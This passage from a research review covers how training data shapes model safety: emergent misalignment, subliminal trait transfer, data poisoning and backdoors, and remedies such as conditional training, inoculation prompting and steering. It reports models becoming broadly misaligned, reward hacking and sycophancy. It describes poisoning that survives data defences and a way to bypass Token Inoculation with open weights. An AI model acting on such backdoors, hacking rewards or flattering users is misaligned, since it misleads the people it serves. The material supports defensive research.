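Even when such documents work, later training can easily cancel their effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules instead of choosing the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced that rate to 13%. In conversation, the model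 still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The researchers ran most experiments only once, and assigning crews is far simpler than the choices that worry safety researchers. But if 164 examples can override 190 million tokens, small mistakes in post-training data could also cancel the more modest benefit of filtering text about AI.

### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

A filter for stories about evil machines would also miss other kinds of text that make a model misbehave. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Models trained this way may praise dictators, recommend crime or express a wish for power, though none of this appears in the fine-tuning data.

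Training a model on wrong advice has the same effect as training it on flawed code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers. The incorrect answers produced substantial misalignment in every area. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to detect and filter out. The effect can be large in open-weight models too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

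The effect of bad data depends on its context as well as its content. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A filter that judged only the code would treat both versions alike. Inoculation prompting uses this effect by asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model does not show it when nobody asks.

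One explanation is that the model already contains a representation of a badly behaved character and that fine-tuning activates it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this idea and reports that bad data from four unrelated fields shared a small set of directions in the model's activations, which were present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the bad data raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

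Tice and colleagues tested whether filtering the pretraining data, where the character may come from, prevents the problem. They fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned, including the filtered model and the one trained on aligned documents. None consistently resisted better than the others. The filter had removed text about bad machines but not the many descriptions of bad people, and a model may be able to learn such a character from those.

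Diluting the bad data can help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed harmful advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, and only one of its six models became significantly misaligned, at 18%. So a filter that catches much of the bad data could be useful even if it misses some. But the persona study found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse.

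All these percentages are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate depends substantially on which model grades the answers and what threshold it uses, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

Training data can cause bad behaviour even when each item in it is harmless. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, described such a case in a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. His team trained a model on innocuous personal facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as Hitler. Even a very thorough safety audit would have passed the data.

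### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and a different group of colleagues reported in 2025, the data has no visible connection to the trait it passes on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment as follows:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the marks between them.
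3. Fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says it is the cat. Cloud and colleagues found this in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The second step is already a perfect content filter, because it leaves only numbers.

The trait seems to pass through small changes in which numbers the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the instruction to love cats pushes the teacher's activations in a certain direction, which slightly changes its choice of numbers. A student trained to produce the same numbers learns a similar push and, with it, the love of cats. The same direction can have other effects in a different model, so the trait usually passes well only between copies of the same model.

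*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared two student models fine-tuned on the same million lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built on Llama named it in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. Their experiments, like the original ones on Qwen, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them:

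*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*W*₀ is a table of original parameters, *B* and *A* are two much narrower tables that training adjusts, *α* sets the size of the correction, and *r*, the rank, is the width of the narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, rank 8 means adjusting about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one case, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 12.9% when the test had no system prompt.

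These conditions make it unlikely that stray text from other companies' models would pass on traits in this way during pretraining. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of another version of the same model, which is common practice. Skills may also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered ordinary, unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student built on the same model to as much as 59.8%, while a control student stayed at 26.6% and a student built on a different model gained nothing. Counting letters is a general skill, so the result does not show that hazardous facts would transfer too.

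### A few hundred poisoned documents

The harm described so far has been accidental, but an attacker can also plant documents on the web in the hope that a developer will collect them for training. This is called data poisoning, and its usual aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as an unusual phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to poison a model of any size they tested. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, in proportion to model size, and varied the number of poisoned documents. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the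 training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

In a corpus the size of the one used for *Deep Ignorance*, 250 documents would be about one in 1.6 million. To leave fewer than 250 in the corpus, a filter would have to catch more than 95% of the planted documents if an attacker planted 5,000, and more than 99% if the attacker planted 25,000. The planted documents may also contain nothing that the filter was built to find.

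This does not mean that 250 stories about evil AI would make a model evil. The main backdoor in the pretraining experiments made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Such a phrase appears almost nowhere else in the data, so little other text counteracts the lesson. A general tendency to deceive competes with everything else the model learns about how an assistant behaves. Tice and colleagues added more than 5 billion tokens about misaligned AI throughout training, and their base model's score changed by only 6 points. They leave open whether a fixed amount of text could change such tendencies in larger models.

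Attackers can also hide a trait in text that looks normal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to natural language and produced poisoned data that worked even when the teacher and student were different models. The attack survived all 11 defences they applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend examining the trained model's behaviour and internal workings as well as its data.

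## How can a model learn from harmful text without imitating it?

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to imitate its training data because each update makes it more likely to produce the text it was just trained on. Developers can reduce this imitation without deleting harmful passages by labelling or rewriting them, so that the model learns their content without learning to write that way by default. During fine-tuning, they can also use prompts that explicitly request a bad behaviour found in the data, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request.

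### Labelling good and bad sentences

Conditional training puts a label on each piece of training text. Earlier researchers had labelled whole documents. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled single sentences, which worked much better. A classifier estimated how toxic each sentence was, and the researchers put one of two special tokens in front of it, meaning "good" or "bad". Suppose a web page contains these sentences:

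> The match ended in a draw. The referee is a worthless idiot. The teams play again on Saturday.

With the special tokens written as words in capitals, the model would train on this version:

> GOOD The match ended in a draw. BAD The referee is a worthless idiot. GOOD The teams play again on Saturday.

An ordinary model learns a single probability for each possible next sentence *x*, which mixes the two kinds:

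*P*(*x*) = *P*(good) × *P*(*x* | good) + *P*(bad) × *P*(*x* | bad).

Conditional training teaches the model *P*(*x* | good) and *P*(*x* | bad) separately. The developer then starts the deployed model's output with the "good" token, so the model writes mostly as it learned to after that token.

Classification errors have different effects here than in filtering. If the classifier labels a harmless sentence as bad, the model still learns from it, whereas a filter would have removed it. But an insult labelled as good does as much damage as one that a filter misses.

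Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, trying to reduce toxic language, leaks of personal information and code that breaks Python's style guide. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the models' output about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, but on personal information and code it also reduced general ability more than any other method. The comparison slightly favoured conditional training, because filtering was applied to whole documents while conditional training labelled single sentences.

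The researchers measured general ability partly by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training did slightly worse than ordinary training on this measure. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that this was because GPT-3's text contains no labels and so differed from the model's training data. On tests of language understanding, conditional training roughly matched ordinary training. It did worse at writing working code, where filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training.

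Labels also worked better when the model saw them throughout pretraining. On personal information, where lower scores are better, a model with labels from the start scored 0.0013, while models that received labels only in the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. The researchers then used another language model to search for prompts that would draw out personal information. The fully labelled model took ten rounds to reach the score that a late-labelled model reached after one. Its scores were still rising after ten rounds, so labelling slowed the attack but did not stop it.

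### Rewriting and tagging harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed harmful text as well as labelling it. They rated web pages for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, using two classifiers and keeping the higher score. They then used a language model to turn the harmful pages into three kinds of new text:

- Rewritten pages keep the facts but add context. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent answers a child's questions about the picture.
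- Refusal dialogues, based on pages rated 4 or 5, show someone making a harmful request and an assistant declining and explaining why.
- Moral education texts turn those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

The researchers also inserted a warning tag at about 5% of positions in harmful text, chosen at random. The model learned to predict the tag as it would any other token, so the tag's probability works as a built-in harm detector. As the model writes, a method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, drops the half most likely to lead to the tag, and chooses the most probable of the rest.

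Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them the same post-training, which included refusals. All the models then refused nearly every harmful request. They differed only after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning. From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above it.

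| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0 |
| Plus warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4 |

Strict filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than no filtering. The researchers think this is because the model was never trained on unsafe text and so had not learned how to respond to it. Most of the improvement came from adding new text, much of which directly demonstrates the behaviour the test measures. In the rows before the last, text about the same subjects has replaced most of the harmful pages. The results therefore support replacing harmful text over deleting it, but are weaker evidence for training on the original pages.

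The tag had to be present during pretraining to have its full effect. When the researchers introduced it only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% when the model had seen it from the start. SafeBeam takes more computation than ordinary sampling because it tracks several continuations instead of writing one, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch back to ordinary sampling.

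### When to start

Safety Pretraining applied these measures from the first token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a later start works better. The researchers trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. They used only safe text until that point.

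The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But when the researchers attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to break refusals, SafeBeam held up better in the models that had started at 20% or 60%.

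Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% and 35.6% for the later ones, and 36.1% for training on safe text only. The clearest difference was on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where the model with the earliest start scored 12.7% and the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. This fits the idea that rewriting preserves facts that a filter would remove, although the extra synthetic text may have helped in other ways.

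Models that started earlier also saw more of the safety material, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has its own effect. They do not know why timing matters, but suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety.

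### Asking for the bad behaviour

All these methods need a classifier to judge huge amounts of text. Inoculation prompting needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour. Two groups tested the idea independently in 2025 and agreed on the name. It works as follows:

1. Take fine-tuning data that teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit.
2. Add an instruction to the prompts that asks for the bad habit.
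3. Fine-tune the model on the original answers.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. With the prompts unchanged, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals.

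They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly in general. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by three different datasets, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, so a model trained on insecure code continued to write insecure code.

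The method also worked against a backdoor. Half of the training data was insecure code whose prompts contained a trigger, and half was secure code without it. During training, the researchers told the model that it was malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token. This largely disabled the trigger, although the instruction did not identify the trigger or the poisoned examples. A developer who suspects a backdoor could therefore use inoculation without first finding the poisoned data, as filtering would require.

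*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four other unwanted behaviors. One was reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it properly, for instance by writing code that gives the right answer only for the example in the test. Another was sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

| Training data and model | Bad habit | Instruction during training | Result |
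|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems, Qwen-2-7B | Reward hacking | Make the code work only on the given test | More correct solutions and less hacking |
| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Rating a review as more positive if it mentions ambience | Give such reviews higher ratings | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Mathematics, Gemma 2B | Sycophancy | Treat the user's solution as correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, but slightly worse mathematics |
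| Reddit replies, Qwen-2-7B | Abuse | Write a mean reply | Less abusive replies with most instructions |

Every training answer in the coding experiment was a hack, but two of the four training instructions produced models that wrote more correct solutions than the model did before fine-tuning. The researchers think the models learned from the hacked answers to follow instructions and use correct Python syntax.

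Anthropic has used the method on a larger scale, in its production reinforcement learning, to defend against the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause. MacDiarmid and colleagues described this use in 2025, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

### Why asking can stop a habit from forming

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. The mathematics of the loss shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives the next token in a bad answer a probability *p*. The loss is −log *p*, and its gradient with respect to *z*, the raw score that the model turns into that probability, is

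∂*L*/∂*z* = *p* − 1.

If *p* is 0.02 without the instruction, the gradient is −0.98, so training strongly increases the token's probability. If the instruction raises *p* to 0.9, the gradient is only −0.1. The parameters have little left to learn because the instruction already produces most of the behaviour.

If this explanation is right, an instruction should work only if it makes the model behave badly before training. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this in four experiments. Instructions that produced the habit more strongly before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Tan and colleagues found that a similarly worded instruction that did not mention the flaw in the code had no protective effect.

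Researchers also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Telling the model during this fine-tuning that it was Bob worked about as well as asking for Spanish. Telling it that it was Alice worked less well than asking for capitals. So an instruction can work by drawing on something the model has already learned, though not reliably.

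The researchers' explanation changed as the work progressed. In a comment on the online post *Inoculation prompting*, someone who worked on the project recalled the original theory that the instruction made the bad behaviour count as obedience. The commenter had come to believe that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the behaviour in the training data, so training does not strengthen the bad character behind that behaviour.

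The method's effectiveness depends heavily on wording. In the sycophancy experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the method much less effective. The developer must also be able to identify and describe the bad habit. In early experiments on coding and Reddit replies, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training.

A drop in bad behaviour can also hide a lack of good behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested the mathematics task with a benchmark that left less room for shortcuts. Someone asking for help needs a model to reject their wrong answer and give the right one, and the models rarely did both.

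### Does the behaviour disappear or wait for a prompt?

When the same instruction appears in every training example, the model may associate everything it learns with that instruction. Removing the instruction could then weaken good habits along with bad ones, which makes this a less useful way to suppress a bad habit. Riché and Warncke call this effect conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*.

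They tested for it in seven experiments based on those of the two original groups. In some runs they replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about honey never spoiling. In others they used up to several thousand rewordings of the real prompt, so that the model could not rely on one fixed text. If only the prompt's meaning mattered, irrelevant sentences should have no effect and rewording should not make the prompt less effective.

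Irrelevant sentences suppressed some habits in most of the experiments, occasionally as well as a real inoculation prompt did. They suppressed neither habit in the experiment with Spanish answers in capitals, and the coding experiment was inconclusive. A fixed inoculation prompt often also suppressed the habit the researchers wanted to keep. Rewording the prompt usually brought that habit back, but tended to bring back the bad one too. With insecure code, rewording cancelled the entire reduction in broad misalignment.

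Another problem Riché and Warncke identified is that if an instruction describes exactly what the training answers do, the model may already produce those answers before training. It then has almost nothing left to learn, so it picks up less of the useful skill as well as less of the bad habit. Some published instructions, such as those asking directly for insecure code, may have worked partly for this reason.

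These experiments used fairly small models and one training run per result. Rewording may also weaken genuine inoculation, so it cannot cleanly separate the two effects. Riché and Warncke still believe that most of the effect is genuine when the method works well.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports that view. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had been pretrained on material designed to make them better behaved. Strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in all three, more than placebo prompts did. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test. If the models had only learned to associate the bad behaviour with the prompt, including the prompt should have fully restored it.

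Even after genuine inoculation, some prompts can still trigger the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could still produce broad misalignment in a model inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with three datasets. The models behaved well in standard tests but badly when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. Training on answers the model had written itself, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

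*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations was a better predictor than the wording of the prompts. Developers could use this similarity to choose test prompts, since a standard test may include none that resemble the inoculation prompt.

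Moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training does not avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token in the inoculation prompts during midtraining. On questions similar to the training data, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with the normal prompt. It rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.51 when it mentioned a quarantine. Even prompts that negated the inoculation prompt often produced bad behaviour.

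Imperfect filtering can leave the same kind of hidden behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. But the rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, and with only 20% insecure code in the data, it was still 22.3% on those prompts. A developer who removes most of the harmful examples could therefore see clean test results from a model that still misbehaves in situations resembling the examples that remain.

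### Steering the model during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea to the model's activations instead of its prompts. It uses a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. To find the direction, researchers prompt the model to show the trait, prompt it not to, and subtract the average activations:

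*v* = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combined 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction to show a trait to get 100 answers per trait. The researchers used another language model to score how strongly the answers expressed the trait.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) sets out two ways to use the vector. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer, they are

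preventative steering, during fine-tuning: *h* → *h* + *cv*

inference-time steering, while the model answers: *h* → *h* − *cv*.

The constant *c* sets the strength of the added vector. The reasoning behind adding a bad trait during training is the same as for an inoculation prompt. Suppose the training answers show sycophancy at a strength of 3 and the vector supplies 2. Training then has to build only the remaining 1 into the parameters, and the developer removes the vector when training ends. Inference-time steering doesn't change the parameters, so it has to counteract the trait every time the model generates text.

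Developers can also use persona vectors to screen data, by measuring how far each training example moves along the direction for a trait and removing the examples that move furthest. This could catch text that a filter based only on the words would miss. But removing an example also removes any useful skill it teaches, which preventative steering lets the model keep. Steering requires access to the model's activations during training, and Wichers and colleagues consider inoculation prompting simpler because it changes only the prompts. Both methods work only on traits the developer has thought to look for.

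### Token Inoculation

Inoculation prompting was designed to address bad behaviour. *Mark, Don't Erase*, which researchers at the South Korean company NAVER published in July 2026, adapts it to hazardous knowledge. Their method, Token Inoculation, starts with a finished chat model and trains it in two stages.

In the first stage, the model continues pretraining on 5,000 of the biology papers collected for WMDP and 10,000 general documents. The researchers scored each sentence in the biology papers for hazard by whether its meaning was closer to terms about manipulating pathogens or to clinical terms, then put a special token before the most hazardous 40.5%. The model learns to associate the token with this material, but it does not learn to write the token, because the loss excludes it.

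The second stage is fine-tuning on three sets of examples:

- 2,000 hazardous questions with their real answers, each with the special token just before the answer
- 500 of the same questions without the token, each with a refusal
- 7,089 harmless questions and conversations with ordinary answers

In normal use the token is absent, so the model should refuse hazardous questions and answer everything else.

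The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, and compared it with refusal training on the same data without the hazardous answers. They also compared it with several other methods, including RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. All scores in the table are percentages, and the MMLU scores are averages over biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology.

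| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |

A score of 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The score therefore reflects which questions the model answers, while the knowledge stays in its parameters. Refusal training blocked more hazardous questions but also many harmless ones, and its results varied widely between runs. The advantage over RMU is much smaller.

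Token Inoculation also performed worse on some other models. On Llama 3.1-8B, the WMDP score fell from 71.8% to 30.2%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 71.9% to 56.2%. On the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, RMU preserved more general knowledge than Token Inoculation did.

People rarely use chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions, so the researchers also asked Qwen2.5-14B questions without answer options. The model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. It also refused 30.1% of benign virology questions, compared with 48.2% after refusal training. This is a major drawback for a virologist, although the model still answered 29.5% of the benign questions correctly, not far below the original model's 34.3%.

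The model trained with RMU refused none of the virology questions, but its answers to hazardous questions were more dangerous than their low accuracy suggests. A wrong answer can still contain useful details about materials or procedures. Language models acting as judges found such details in 13.8% of the RMU model's hazardous responses, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 3.5% for refusal training, the lowest rate. The researchers ran each method only once in this part of the study.

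Most of the benefit seems to come from the fine-tuning stage. The researchers combined safety and usefulness in a single score from 0 to 1, and the full method scored 0.831 on the multiple-choice tests. When they left the hazardous sentences unmarked in the first stage, it still scored 0.701. They report that models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge refused more precisely.

Dependence on a fixed cue weakens inoculation prompting, but this method relies on one deliberately because the developer controls the cue. Users of a closed model gain nothing by typing the special token into a question. When the researchers tried this, the refusal rate on hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But anyone with the model's parameters can put the token just before the answer, where it appeared in the training data and where the model has learned to follow it with a hazardous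 answer. The researchers therefore assume a closed model and say that an open-weight release would need other defences as well.

The study did not compare Token Inoculation with data filtering. Every model had already finished ordinary pretraining, so the results do not show whether marking hazardous text protects a closed model better than removing it before pretraining.

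## Must a model have seen harmful text to recognise and refuse it?

Critics of filtering argue that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to handle it well. Wu (2021), in *Filtering vs finetuning*, made an early version of this argument about racist language. A developer can remove racist documents from the training data, but a user can still ask the model for an essay defending a racist thesis. The model may write a passable essay because it has read plenty of essays and statements similar to the thesis, and nothing in its training has taught it to object. Wu preferred to keep the documents and fine-tune the model to argue against such theses. Wu compared this to teaching a child about racism instead of sheltering the child from it, but called the analogy "very imperfect".

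Wu granted that filtering is easier than fine-tuning, which requires good examples and difficult decisions about how the model should behave. But Wu expected filtering's advantage to shrink as models improved, since they would need fewer examples to learn the developer's values. The same trend could weaken the case for exposing models to harmful text, because a model that learns quickly might need only a few examples of racism to recognise it.

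The argument has three premises:

1. To refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, a model must be able to tell them apart.
2. To tell them apart, it needs a clear internal concept of the harm.
3. To form a clear concept, it must train on many examples of the harm.

If all three are true, filtering makes refusals worse.

### Does the model itself have to recognise the harm?

The developer of a closed model can leave much of the work of recognising harmful text to a separate classifier. The developer can train the classifier on harmful text while keeping that text out of the training data for the model that answers questions. Users of an open-weight model can switch the classifier off, so the developer can rely only on what the model itself has learned.

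A model also has less need to refuse questions it cannot answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who stops a model refusing questions about bombs gains little if the model never learned how to build one. Filtering out knowledge does not prevent a model from writing racist essays, which take no special knowledge. It also fails when the user supplies the missing documents. A model that tries to answer without the knowledge it needs may mislead people who ask innocent questions. Refusals therefore still matter after filtering, though more for abuse than for dangerous knowledge.

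### What toxicity filters do to detection

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested whether removing toxic text from training data makes a model worse at recognising it. The researchers pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with the Perspective classifier and removed documents above a chosen threshold. For comparison, they used an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

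They then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested how well the models could tell the two apart. They also measured how often the models wrote toxic text and how well they answered ordinary questions. The table shows percentage changes relative to the model trained on all the data.

| Documents removed | Data kept (%) | Toxicity detection | Toxic output | Question answering |
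|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92 | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95 | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86 | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76 | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61 | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

Filtering made detection worse, as the argument predicts, but the effect was small compared with the drop in toxic output. Perspective scored both the training text for filtering and the model's output, so the filtered model had a slight advantage on the toxicity measure.

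The strictest filter lowered scores most on DynaHate, a set of examples designed to be difficult for classifiers. On the harder of two rounds, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. So even a model that had seen little toxic text could learn to spot most of it from labelled examples, but it did worse on the hard cases.

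Strict filters also leave less text to learn from, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the losses in question answering. It is less likely to explain the losses in detection. Detection improved by 1.8% when they removed more than half of C4 for low quality, and it also improved when the inverse filter removed 8% of the data. The kind of text removed therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

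These experiments measured detection. A model must detect harmful text to refuse it, but may still not refuse after detecting it. The experiments also measured toxic output before any training to reduce it, whereas the models people use have usually had such training.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic pretraining data makes a model easier to correct afterwards. (This is a different team from the one that built WMDP.) Their reasoning starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The directions for different features must then overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature *i* as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

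*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*.

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, where *N* is greater than *M*, the most entangled feature must satisfy

max *E*ᵢ ≥ √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)).

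For three features in two dimensions, the limit is √(1/4), or 0.5. The features reach it when their lines are 60 degrees apart, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. If two features move closer together, the third has more room, but those two become harder to separate.

Li and colleagues suspected that a model trained on clean text represents toxicity close to some unrelated but more common concept, so pushing the model away from toxicity would disturb the other concept too. They first tested the idea on a tiny network with four dimensions and 12 features, some of which appeared less often in the training data. As they added examples of the rare features, the entanglement of these features fell sharply towards the average for the others.

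They then trained Olmo-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, while 4chan's share of the total ranged from 0% to 25%. They trained two models at each level.

The researchers tested whether the models had formed a clearer concept of toxicity by training linear probes to recognise toxic text from the models' activations. They trained one probe for each attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens. Average probe accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text in the training data than with none, and more heads had especially accurate probes. This supports the link between seeing toxic examples and forming a clear concept of toxicity, though the average gain is small.

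The differences were larger when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic. The table compares models trained on clean data with models trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is the score, from 0 to 100, that Perspective gave the models' continuations of Toxigen prompts. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each treatment damaged the model.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
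|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

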